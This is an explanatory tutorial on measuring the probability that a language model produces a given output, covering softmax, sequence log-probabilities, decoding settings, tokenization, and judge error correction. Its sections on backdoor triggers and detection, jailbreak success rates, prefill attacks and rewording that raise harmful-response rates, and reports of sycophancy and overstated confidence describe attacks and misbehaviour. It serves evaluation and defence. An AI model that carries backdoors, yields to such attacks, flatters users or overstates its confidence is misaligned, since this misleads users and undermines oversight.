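# Measuring how likely a language model is to give a particular output

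## What a language model's probability for a response is

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Given the beginning of a text, it returns a probability for every possible next piece. A chatbot writes its answers by picking one of those pieces, adding it to the text and running the prediction again. Because each step comes with probabilities, any response, however odd, has a definite probability of being exactly what the model writes for a given input.

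People measure this probability for different reasons. A company about to release a chatbot may want to know how often it will give out dangerous instructions, and if the true rate is one in ten million, a test with a few thousand questions will almost certainly produce no examples. A programmer using the chatbot may want to know whether to believe its answer. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger might wonder whether it contains a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input includes a secret phrase. The same arithmetic applies in all these cases, and most of it needs only multiplication and logarithms.

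### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note that tokens match words fairly closely in English and much less well in other languages. One of their German examples splits 12 words into 27 tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of tokens or more. At every step, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit. A logit can be any real number, so it is not yet a probability.

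The softmax formula does the conversion. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or operator chooses. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured a cup of" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

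| Next token | Logit | $e^{z}$ | Probability at $\tau = 1$ | $e^{z/0.5}$ | Probability at $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 54.60 | 0.87 |
| coffee | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 7.39 | 0.12 |
| water | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three does not change the probabilities. At temperature 1, a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely. Halving the temperature doubles every difference, which raises this ratio to $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and gives the most likely token a larger share of the probability. Temperatures above 1 shrink the differences and flatten the distribution.

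Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model has some chance, perhaps an extremely small one, of writing any string. Asking how often a model produces a given output is therefore usually more useful than asking whether it can.

The program still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the example always continues with "tea". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "water" turns up about 9 times in 100 at temperature 1. Jurafsky and Martin explain why neither method is popular. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, and the same input always gives the same output. Plain sampling produces weird sentences because the vocabulary contains so many unlikely tokens that, although each is rare, together they come up often. Operators compromise by lowering the temperature or by using top-k sampling, which keeps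 only the k highest-scoring tokens at each step, gives the rest a probability of exactly zero, and rescales the probabilities of those it keeps. A response's probability therefore depends on the decoding settings as well as the model, and a figure reported without the settings is hard to interpret.

### From one token to a whole response

The chain rule of probability extends all this to a complete response. Write $x$ for the input and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response. Then

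$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The sequence probability is the probability of the first token given the input, multiplied by the probability of the second token given the input and the first, and so on through the last token. The formula is exact and does not assume that the tokens are independent, because each token's probability is conditioned on the input and all earlier tokens.

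Jurafsky and Martin give an example small enough to check by hand. Their toy model is built from word counts in queries to a restaurant information system, and it predicts each word from only the word before it, whereas a modern model uses all the preceding text. For the query "I want English food", the probabilities are 0.25 for starting with "I", 0.33 for "want" after "I", 0.0011 for "English" after "want", 0.5 for "food" after "English", and 0.68 for stopping after "food". Their product is about 0.000031, or one query in 32,000, and it is this small mainly because "English" rarely follows "want".

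The last factor, the probability of stopping, is easy to forget. A model ends a response by producing a special end-of-response token, which has a probability like any other token. Without this factor, the product is the probability that a response begins with these words, which includes all the longer responses that continue from them. Jurafsky and Martin add that without an end symbol, the probabilities of all sentences of a given length add up to 1, so there is a separate distribution for each length rather than a single distribution over all sentences.

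Programs almost never carry out this multiplication directly, since the product shrinks too fast. A response of 500 tokens with a typical token probability of 0.2 has a sequence probability of around $10^{-350}$. The smallest positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can hold is about $5 \times 10^{-324}$, so the computer would store zero. The remedy is to add logarithms:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

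The 500-token response then has a log-probability of about −805, which is easy to store. In the restaurant query, the five natural logarithms are −1.39, −1.11, −6.81, −0.69 and −0.39. They add up to −10.39, and $e^{-10.39}$ is 0.000031, the same probability as before. A log-probability is always zero or negative, and values closer to zero mean more likely text.

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that A has two equally likely endings while B has only one. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a response with probability 0.30, but the response that starts with B has probability 0.40.

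Something similar happens in real models. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B, an older model from Meta, a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and computed the probability that it would continue with the novel's exact words. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, the probability was 0.1431, or about one attempt in seven. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different continuation, so testing with it alone would have suggested that the model does not reproduce the passage. A single greedy run is therefore weak evidence that a model won't reproduce copyrighted text or give a harmful answer.

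### Three things that go by the name of confidence

A high sequence probability invites the thought that the model is confident, and from there it is a short step to thinking the answer is probably right. But "confidence" covers three different quantities in this literature:

- the probability that the model emits the response, which is a fact about the model and its settings;
- the probability that the response is correct, which also depends on the world;
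- the certainty that the model expresses in words, as when it ends an answer with "I am 95% sure".

The third is text that the model generates token by token, like the rest of its output. Nothing in that process requires a stated "95%" to match either of the other two.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured token probability, accuracy, and stated confidence on the same questions. They gave five small open models (roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters) questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam with ten options. They had each model produce a single token and recorded the probability of its answer letter, rescaled over the valid letters. In a follow-up question, they asked the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The models got only 16 to 29 percent of the questions right. Their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78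 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities.

Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not reverse either gap for any model. The gap seems to depend on difficulty, since on easier benchmarks the stated numbers often matched the observed rate of correct answers no worse than the token probabilities did (this match is called calibration). The models tested were also small. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of 16 confidence measures, found that on questions with one right answer, the stated confidence of the much larger GPT-4.1 separated good answers from bad ones far better than that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

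A model's stated confidence may not be an attempt to estimate the probability that its answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested how well stated confidence predicted whether the answer was correct and whether the model would later stand by it or abstain when given the choice. In four ordinary models and four reasoning models, stated confidence predicted the later choice substantially better than it predicted correctness. This suggests that "I am 95% sure" is closer in meaning to "I am going to go with this" than to a forecast of being right.

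The first two quantities can also differ without anyone making an error. If a model is asked to name an animal that lives in the desert, knows twenty good answers and spreads its probability evenly over them, each answer has a probability of 0.05, even though all twenty are correct. *Why Don't You Know?* generalizes this to N equally valid answers, each with probability 1/N, so a method that equates low probability with ignorance will give a model a lower score for knowing more answers. Ambiguous questions can have the opposite effect. When the researchers removed the detail that made a question answerable, the models mostly settled on one reading and answered it with high probability, although they should have asked what the question meant.

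### Backdoors, triggers and target responses

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a style of writing. The target response is the output that the person who planted the backdoor wants. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

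*Gaperon* (2025) introduced a family of English-French models whose developers deliberately added harmless sequences of three Latin words to the training data for other researchers to study. One sequence makes the model switch from English to French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, tested it on the 8-billion-parameter version, where the three words make up nine tokens. Adding them to an English text made the model continue in French 98.9 percent of the time. Here the Latin words are the trigger and a continuation in French is the target response. The trigger also worked with the words in other orders, at least 96 percent of the time for four of them and 70 percent of the time for the full reversal.

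*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a detector built on this idea, attributes the effect on output probabilities to repetition in training. Suppose an attacker poisons 10 percent of a training set of 10,000 examples, attaching the same target string to each poisoned one, and training passes over the data three times. The model is trained on the target 3,000 times and on each ordinary answer three times, so it memorizes the target. When the trigger appears, the model gives each token of the target a probability close to 1. In ordinary prose, the top token's probability drops wherever several continuations would do. The difference grows with length because the token probabilities multiply. Twenty tokens at 0.995 each have a joint probability of 0.90, compared with about one in a million for twenty tokens at 0.5 each.

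This reasoning has two limits. First, a model can also memorise harmless text, such as famous novels, licences and prayers, so a quotation might look like a string planted by an attacker. Second, the reasoning assumes that the backdoor produces a fixed string. Gaperon's backdoor produces French in general, and a French continuation presumably has as many open choices as an English one. The Latin words raise the probability of French from small to nearly 1, which is unusual, but noticing this requires already having some idea of where to look.

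### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each case a score and flags the case if the score passes a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of bad cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. For example, suppose three backdoored responses score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags two of the three backdoored responses (a true positive rate of 67 percent) and one of the four harmless ones (a false positive rate of 25 percent). Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, while lowering it to 0.35 flags all three backdoored responses but keeps the false positive.

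A detector's measured miss rate depends on what counts as a bad case. Wang and colleagues count a response as backdoored only if it contains the complete target, so failing to flag an input whose trigger didn't work is not a miss. The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare bad cases are. If one response in 10,000 is backdoored, a detector that catches every backdoored response but has a 1 percent false positive rate will raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one.

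AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. In the example there are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The bad responses scoring 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all four harmless ones, and the one scoring 0.4 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would leave it at 0.92, even if the scores were no longer sensible probabilities.

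AUROC can also measure how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) used it this way in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, testing a small Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 percent, but only 65.1 percent of its answers were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.838 in a separate run on the same benchmark.

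## Deciding which probability to measure

The chain rule gives the probability of one exact response, which is often not the number anyone needs. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and, at temperature 1, its responses have these probabilities:

| Response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 |
| Canberra. | 0.20 |
| It's Canberra. | 0.15 |
| Sydney | 0.10 |
| anything else | 0.05 |

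The probability that the model answers "Canberra" depends on which responses count and how the output is decoded. The exact string, without a full stop, has probability 0.50. If every response that means Canberra counts, the probability is 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.85, assuming nothing in the last row means the same. If "Canberra" is a single token, it is the most likely first token and stopping is the most likely next step, so under greedy decoding the exact string has probability 1.

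The probability that a model gives a particular output is undefined until the person measuring it chooses an event and a source of randomness. The event is the set of responses that count. The source of randomness is what varies from trial to trial, which can be the response, the input, or both.

### What counts as the output

For a fixed input $x$, the probability of an event $E$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses in it:

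$$P(E \mid x) = \sum_{y \in E} P(y \mid x)$$

If the event is one exact string, its probability is the product of its token probabilities. An exact match suits passwords and planted target strings, where one wrong character matters. It suits copied text less well, because a copy with a few small changes should still count. Cooper and colleagues therefore also measure the probability of any continuation within a set distance of the original passage.

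Counting by meaning requires a rule for deciding which strings mean the same thing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write this rule as a function $B$ that assigns each response to a class $k$:

$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, B(x,y) = k} P(y \mid x)$$

In their experiments, $B$ is a strong second model that reduces each response to a short standard answer, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall in the same class. The definition works for any $B$, so someone has to choose one. A rule that puts "Canberra, or possibly Sydney" in the Canberra class gives that class a higher probability than a rule that keeps hedged answers separate. Nobody can list every string in a class, so people estimate its probability by sampling responses and counting how many fall in it.

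For a behaviour such as giving dangerous instructions, a judge $J$ (a rule or a second model) returns 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't:

$$P(J = 1 \mid x) = \sum_{y} J(x,y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability of the input. The judge's cut-off is part of the definition. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy, which is agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, with a judge that scored each response from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and again for coherence. A response counted only if both scores were at least 50. Raising either cut-off would define a narrower event.

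A keyword probability is a different kind of quantity, because it takes the beginning of the response as given:

$$P(w \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $w$ is the keyword and $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ are the tokens before it. Suppose responses starting with "It's" have a total probability of 0.16, made up of 0.15 for "It's Canberra." and 0.01 for wrong answers. Given that start, the probability of "Canberra" is 0.15/0.16, or about 0.94. That is higher than any of the sampling probabilities above, but it applies only to the 16 percent of responses that start with "It's".

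Many current models also write a reasoning trace, a stretch of working that comes before the final answer and that the user may not see. If the event concerns only the final answer $a$, its probability is a sum over every trace $r$ that could lead there:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Multiplying the token probabilities of one trace and its answer gives only one term of this sum, usually a very small one. Angell and colleagues note that their sampling method still works if the judge reads only the answer. If the judge also reads the trace, the method estimates the probability of a different event, since a model can discuss something harmful in the trace and then refuse in its answer.

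### Random responses or random inputs

An elicitation probability keeps the input fixed and lets the response vary. Some researchers do the reverse. They draw inputs from a distribution $D$, decode greedily so that each input $x$ has exactly one response $g(x)$, and ask how often that response belongs to the event:

$$P_{x \sim D}\big[J(x, g(x)) = 1\big]$$

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) takes this approach for models with downloadable weights. It defines the event as a response whose severity score passes a threshold. If both the input and the response vary, as they do when the public uses a chatbot, the relevant number is the average elicitation probability over inputs, $E_{x \sim D}[P(J = 1 \mid x)]$.

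These numbers can differ a lot for the same model. For example, a model might receive ten equally common inputs. For one input, the probability of a harmful response is 0.6, and greedy decoding produces one. For each of the other nine, the probability is 0.01, and greedy decoding produces a refusal. The greedy rate of harmful responses over random inputs is then 0.10, while the average over inputs with sampled responses is (0.6 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.069. For a single input, the probability is either 0.6 or 0.01.

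Angell and colleagues compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling on 313 harmful requests, none of them altered to get around a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of them under greedy decoding. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1, 74.0 percent of the requests produced at least one response that the judge marked as harmful. Qwen2.5-7B had the same rate under greedy decoding but 63.9 percent with repeated sampling, so greedy decoding did not show the difference between the two models.

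The probability of an output can also change greatly when the input is reworded. The same researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording. Anyone who reports a probability for a question has to say whether it covers the exact wording or the many ways people might ask.

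When inputs vary, how meaningful the result is depends on the collection they come from. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten political requests that a published benchmark treats as forbidden. Under OpenAI's usage policy, answering was clearly prohibited for one request, borderline for seven, and clearly acceptable for two. Counting all ten answers as failures would therefore overstate how often a model breaks the policy.

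The number of attempts matters too. If each response belongs to the event with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $K$ responses does is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an example in which $p = 0.01$ and 90 attempts raise the probability of at least one success to about 60 percent. (A jailbreak is an input designed to get round a model's refusals.) Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had a success rate of 0.89 and another 0.31. The first method had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, and the second had one.

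They also repeated part of that study with two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under most decoding settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Both can be true because the same average can come from different distributions. For example, if two requests have success probabilities of 0.4 and 0, the average is 0.2, but only the first is likely to succeed in 49 attempts. If both have a probability of 0.2, the average is the same, but both will almost certainly succeed at least once. Higher temperatures spread the probability of success across requests in roughly this way.

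### Three stand-ins for a harmful answer

Jones and colleagues wanted to know how likely a model was to give useful instructions for making any of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They had a second model write 100,000 queries per substance, so that they could use a small test set to forecast the riskiest queries in a large deployment. Sampling and judging many responses to every query would have taken too much compute, so in most of their experiments they measured something easier.

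The simplest stand-in is the probability of one specific sentence that contains the key fact. Running the model once over the query and the sentence gives every token probability, with no sampling. But the same fact can be worded in many ways, and the measurement leaves out equally harmful sentences, such as one that lists two ingredients in the opposite order. If the chosen sentence is harmful, its probability is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, but the bound may be very loose. It may also rank queries wrongly, because a query that leads the model to answer in a numbered list will score low even if the list is very harmful. Angell and colleagues describe this handcrafted target as a limitation of the forecasts.

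The keyword stand-in takes the same sentence and measures only the probability of its most informative word, given the query and the words before it. It takes just as little compute and gives larger numbers, but it skips the step at which a model would normally refuse. Suppose the opening words have a probability of one in a million and the keyword follows them with probability 0.8. The keyword measure is then 0.8, although the model would produce the opening words and the keyword on its own only about 8 times in 10 million. The larger figure is the right one for an attacker who can prefill the response, which means writing its first words and making the model continue from them.

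Repeated sampling comes closest to measuring how likely a model is to give a certain kind of output, because it doesn't depend on one exact sentence. Jones and colleagues drew 100 responses per query and measured the share with useful instructions, going up to 500 when fewer than ten queries for a substance had produced any. For 10,000 queries, this takes at least a million responses. The measurement is still coarse for any single query, since one with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 will produce no useful instructions in 100 samples about 90 percent of the time. The estimate also depends on how responses are judged. Jones and colleagues counted a response as useful if it contained the keyword, so a refusal that mentioned the word would count, but instructions that used a synonym would not.

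### How the judge's errors enter the estimate

Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 7B for each of 50 harmful requests and used three automated judges to assess them. They counted a request as successful if at least one of its responses was. One judge accepted any response that contained none of the listed refusal phrases, and by that standard all 50 requests succeeded. The share was 80 percent with a trained classifier and 50 percent with a larger model following a written rubric. One of the researchers also read responses and, using informal criteria, estimated the share at roughly 42 percent. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

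The gap was wider for a jailbreak that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate across three models was 96.0 percent when judged by refusal phrases and 2.7 percent when judged by the rubric. Of 50 responses checked from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

Even a judge that applies the right definition makes mistakes. If $\alpha$ is the true probability of the event, TPR the judge's true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate for single responses is

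$$r = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

For rare events, the second term dominates, just as false alarms outnumber correct ones when a detector looks for rare backdoors. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge flags every harmful response but also 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. In a million responses, it flags about 1,100, of which only 100 are harmful. The measured rate is 0.0011, eleven times the true rate. A model that never wrote anything harmful would have a measured rate of 0.0010 with the same judge, so the two models would look almost the same. Sampling more responses reduces the random error in the measured rate but doesn't correct the bias from false alarms.

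Solving the equation for $\alpha$ gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language-model judges. They estimate the two error rates from a set of responses with human labels and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. For a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 that accepts 30 percent of responses, about 200 labels narrow the interval to a width of 0.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, because its denominator is then near zero.

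An interval 0.1 wide is useless for an event with probability 0.0001. In the example above, estimating the FPR as 0.0011 instead of 0.0010 brings the corrected rate down to zero, and estimating it as 0.0009 doubles it. Getting the FPR to within about 10 percent would take roughly 100,000 labelled harmless responses, which would yield around 100 false positives, give or take 10. Having people read the 1,100 flagged responses and count the harmful ones takes much less labelling, and leaves uncounted only the harmful responses that the judge missed.

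*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes a similar correction, multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful). In one comparison, the jailbreak method with the highest measured rate had the lowest rate after correction. In the same paper, four common safety judges performed close to chance on responses to jailbreak attempts when compared with more than 6,000 human labels. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals, so this result applies to the hard cases.

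False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 10,000, then 10,000 harmless responses have a 63 percent chance of including at least one false positive. This is a reason for caution about the 74.0 percent that Angell and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B, and they name judge error as a limitation. The judge can't have erred that often on every model, because only 17.9 percent of the requests had any flagged response with Olmo-3-7B, but its error rate may differ between models.

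Such differences can distort a comparison even when the judge's overall accuracy is the same on both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each, yet the expected measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. This happens, for example, if the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second.

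### Matching the event to the purpose

| Purpose | Event | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model reproduces a known passage | The exact text, or any text within a set distance of it | Response |
| Deciding whether to trust a short factual answer | Any response with the same meaning | Response |
| Measuring the risk from one known request | Any response a judge marks as harmful, with human checks of those it flags | Response |
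| Measuring the risk from an attacker who can prefill | A keyword or harmful continuation, given the attacker's opening words | Rest of the response |
| Estimating how often harm occurs in ordinary use | Any response a judge marks as harmful | Input and response |
| Testing a suspected trigger with a known target | The exact target response, with and without the trigger | Response |

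## Computing the probability of one exact response

Anyone who can read a model's token probabilities can compute the probability of an exact response from a single run, with no sampling. The model returns a prediction of the next token at every position in a text, so these steps are enough:

1. Format the input exactly as the model receives it in use, including any system instructions and the markers that separate the speakers.
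2. Append the tokens of the chosen response, finishing with the end-of-response token.
3. Run the model once over the whole sequence.
4. For each response token, go to the position just before it, convert the logits there to log-probabilities, and take the one that belongs to that token.
5. Add these log-probabilities. The tokens of the input contribute nothing to the sum.

Suppose the question is how many legs a dog has and the chosen response is "Four legs."

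| Response token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| legs | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| . | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| end of response | 0.99 | −0.010 |
| Whole response | 0.68 | −0.39 |

This is usually called teacher forcing, because the person scoring the response supplies each token regardless of what the model would have picked. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, used such probabilities to find training text that a model can reproduce. To check the computed values, they had a 6.9-billion-parameter model write 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the chance of seeing the passage at least once matched the prediction. Their code built up the sum one token at a time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight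 language models*, pointed out that a single run of the model is enough, and scored 10,000 passages with a small model in two and a half minutes on four graphics processors (GPUs).

### Mistakes and how they show

Most mistakes in this procedure produce a believable number instead of an error message. The most useful check is to let the model generate a response in its normal set-up, record the log-probability of each token as it appears, and then score the same tokens with the procedure above. The two lists should agree except for rounding. For a short response, another check is to sample repeatedly and count how often the response appears. If the computed probability is 0.68, then 1,000 samples should contain the response about 680 times, and a count of 500 means something is wrong.

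Using the wrong chat template is probably the easiest mistake to make. Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format that marks where each turn begins and ends. If the scoring program leaves out these markers or uses another model's, it computes the probability of the response given a different input than intended. Low scores for the model's own ordinary responses are a sign of this mistake, and they often come from the first few tokens or the end token.

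Smaller formatting errors are harder to notice because the results can still look plausible. While repeating the earlier experiments, Cooper and colleagues found that Hayes and colleagues' code had left out the marker that begins a text. For one model, adding it raised the share of passages with a probability above zero from 5.27 to 5.52 percent and lowered the share that greedy decoding reproduced from 0.76 to 0.74 percent.

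Leaving out the end token changes the dog example only from 0.677 to 0.684, but the effect can be much larger. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, give an example in which a model answers a question about the Sistine Chapel. It starts with "vatican" with probability 0.8, then stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4. The response "vatican" therefore has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and "vatican city" has 0.32. Without end tokens, the two would score 0.8 and 0.32, which add up to 1.12. A total above 1 for different responses to the same input is a sure sign of this mistake, although a total below 1 doesn't rule it out. (Dividing each log-probability by the response's length, a common adjustment, also produces numbers that need not add up to 1.)

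The 0.8 is the probability that a response begins with this text, not that this text is the whole response. People often confuse the two when a length limit cuts a response off, because the saved text then has no end token. A response exactly as long as the limit may have been cut off. Some chat models also have separate tokens for the end of a turn and the end of a document. Appending the wrong one gives a last token with a probability near zero.

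Off-by-one errors come from the fact that the logits at each token's position are predictions for the next token. A program that looks up "Four" in the logits at its own position gets the probability that another "Four" comes next. Nearly every token then looks very unlikely, even in text the model has just written. A smaller error is to align the logits correctly but start one token late. In the dog example, that drops the 0.90 and gives 0.75 instead of 0.68, which looks reasonable. Counting the log-probabilities reveals this error, since there should be one for each response token.

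### One string, many token sequences

The procedure scores a sequence of tokens, but different token sequences can spell the same string of characters. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a vocabulary containing a, b, c, ab, ca and cab. A model can write "cab" as one token, as c and ab, as ca and b, or letter by letter. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, the tokenizers of most current models always split a given text the same way, while the number of other possible splits grows exponentially with the text's length. A model is trained only on the default split of each text, but softmax gives the others some probability too.

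The probability that the model writes a string $s$ is therefore a sum over all the token sequences $v$ that spell it:

$$P(s \mid x) = \sum_{v \text{ spells } s} P(v \mid x)$$

Scoring the default split gives one term of this sum, which is a lower bound on the total. Computing the whole sum is rarely possible. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows an efficient method, and counts more than $10^{267}$ splits for its own abstract. Researchers instead estimate the sum by sampling splits and reweighting them.

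Chirkova and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-2 and BLOOM, and found that including splits other than the default typically changed a text's log-probability by less than 0.5 percent. The largest change was 2 percent, for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches. But when a text is long, even a small percentage change in its log-probability can multiply its probability many times. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, including the other splits made a difference of 0.005 bits per character. At that rate, the probability summed over all splits is about 7 percent larger than the default split's probability for a 20-character answer, and $2^5 = 32$ times as large for a 1,000-character text.

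Rare words account for much of the difference. Geh and colleagues found no meaningful gap for the test questions they examined, but they give exceptions. In Google's Gemma model, the default split of "tongueless" ("tong", "uel", "ess") has 47 percent of the word's probability, while the more natural split ("tongue", "less") has 52 percent. For the made-up word "Hypnopaturist", the default split has 0.04 percent and another has 99.48 percent, so scoring only the default would give a probability about 2,500 times too low.

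Models do produce these other splits. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, had one model translate the same sentence into German repeatedly. It wrote the same German sentence once in 26 tokens and once in 28, so customers who pay by the token could be charged different amounts for identical text. Across four tasks in German, between 5 and 29 percent of the outputs of two open models differed from the default split in at least one place.

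The share of texts with a non-default split can be higher still when the model generates without a prompt. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated how much a model's predictions improve when it can use only default splits. The improvement in bits equals $-\log_2 Z$, where $Z$ is the share of generated texts that use the default split throughout. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 1.4 bits, so $Z$ is about 0.38. This is compatible with the small gaps above, because even a long text with only one unusual split doesn't count towards $Z$. Geh and colleagues found that most texts with non-default splits were code or in languages other than English.

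The safest way to score a response that the model has already written is to save the tokens it generated and score those. Saving only the text and converting it back to tokens may produce a different sequence with a much lower probability. A string's frequency among sampled responses includes every way of splitting it into tokens, so for unusual words the frequency can exceed the probability computed from one split, even when the code is correct.

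### The probability after temperature and truncation

The raw logits give the probability of a response at temperature 1 with no truncation. If the deployed model uses other settings, the scoring program has to apply them at every step. Besides top-k sampling, a common way to truncate the list of tokens is top-p or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In both cases, if $K_t$ is the set of tokens kept at step $t$, the new probability is

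$$q(y_t) = \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\sum_{v \in K_t} P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})} \quad \text{if } y_t \in K_t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In the dog example, suppose only three tokens can follow "Four":

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| legs | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| . | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| paws | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0 |

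With top-p at 0.9, "Four paws." has a probability of exactly zero and a log-probability of minus infinity, however likely its other tokens are. If the program applies temperature 0.5 before top-p 0.9, "legs" alone reaches 0.96, so top-p removes the other two tokens and "legs" has probability 1.

Zeros are common for long strings, because a single token outside the kept set makes the probability of the whole string zero. In the email experiment with the missing start marker, about 95 percent of the passages had a probability of exactly zero for this reason. Such a zero depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Hayes and colleagues tested one 50-token passage that had a probability of 16.2 percent under top-k sampling with k = 40 but zero under greedy decoding, because one correct token was only the model's second choice.

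Someone assessing a particular product should use its settings. If users can change the settings, or can download the model and run it themselves, the untruncated probability is also worth reporting. Serving programs differ in whether they return log-probabilities from before or after these adjustments, so the assessor needs to check which kind they have.

### Why repeated runs disagree

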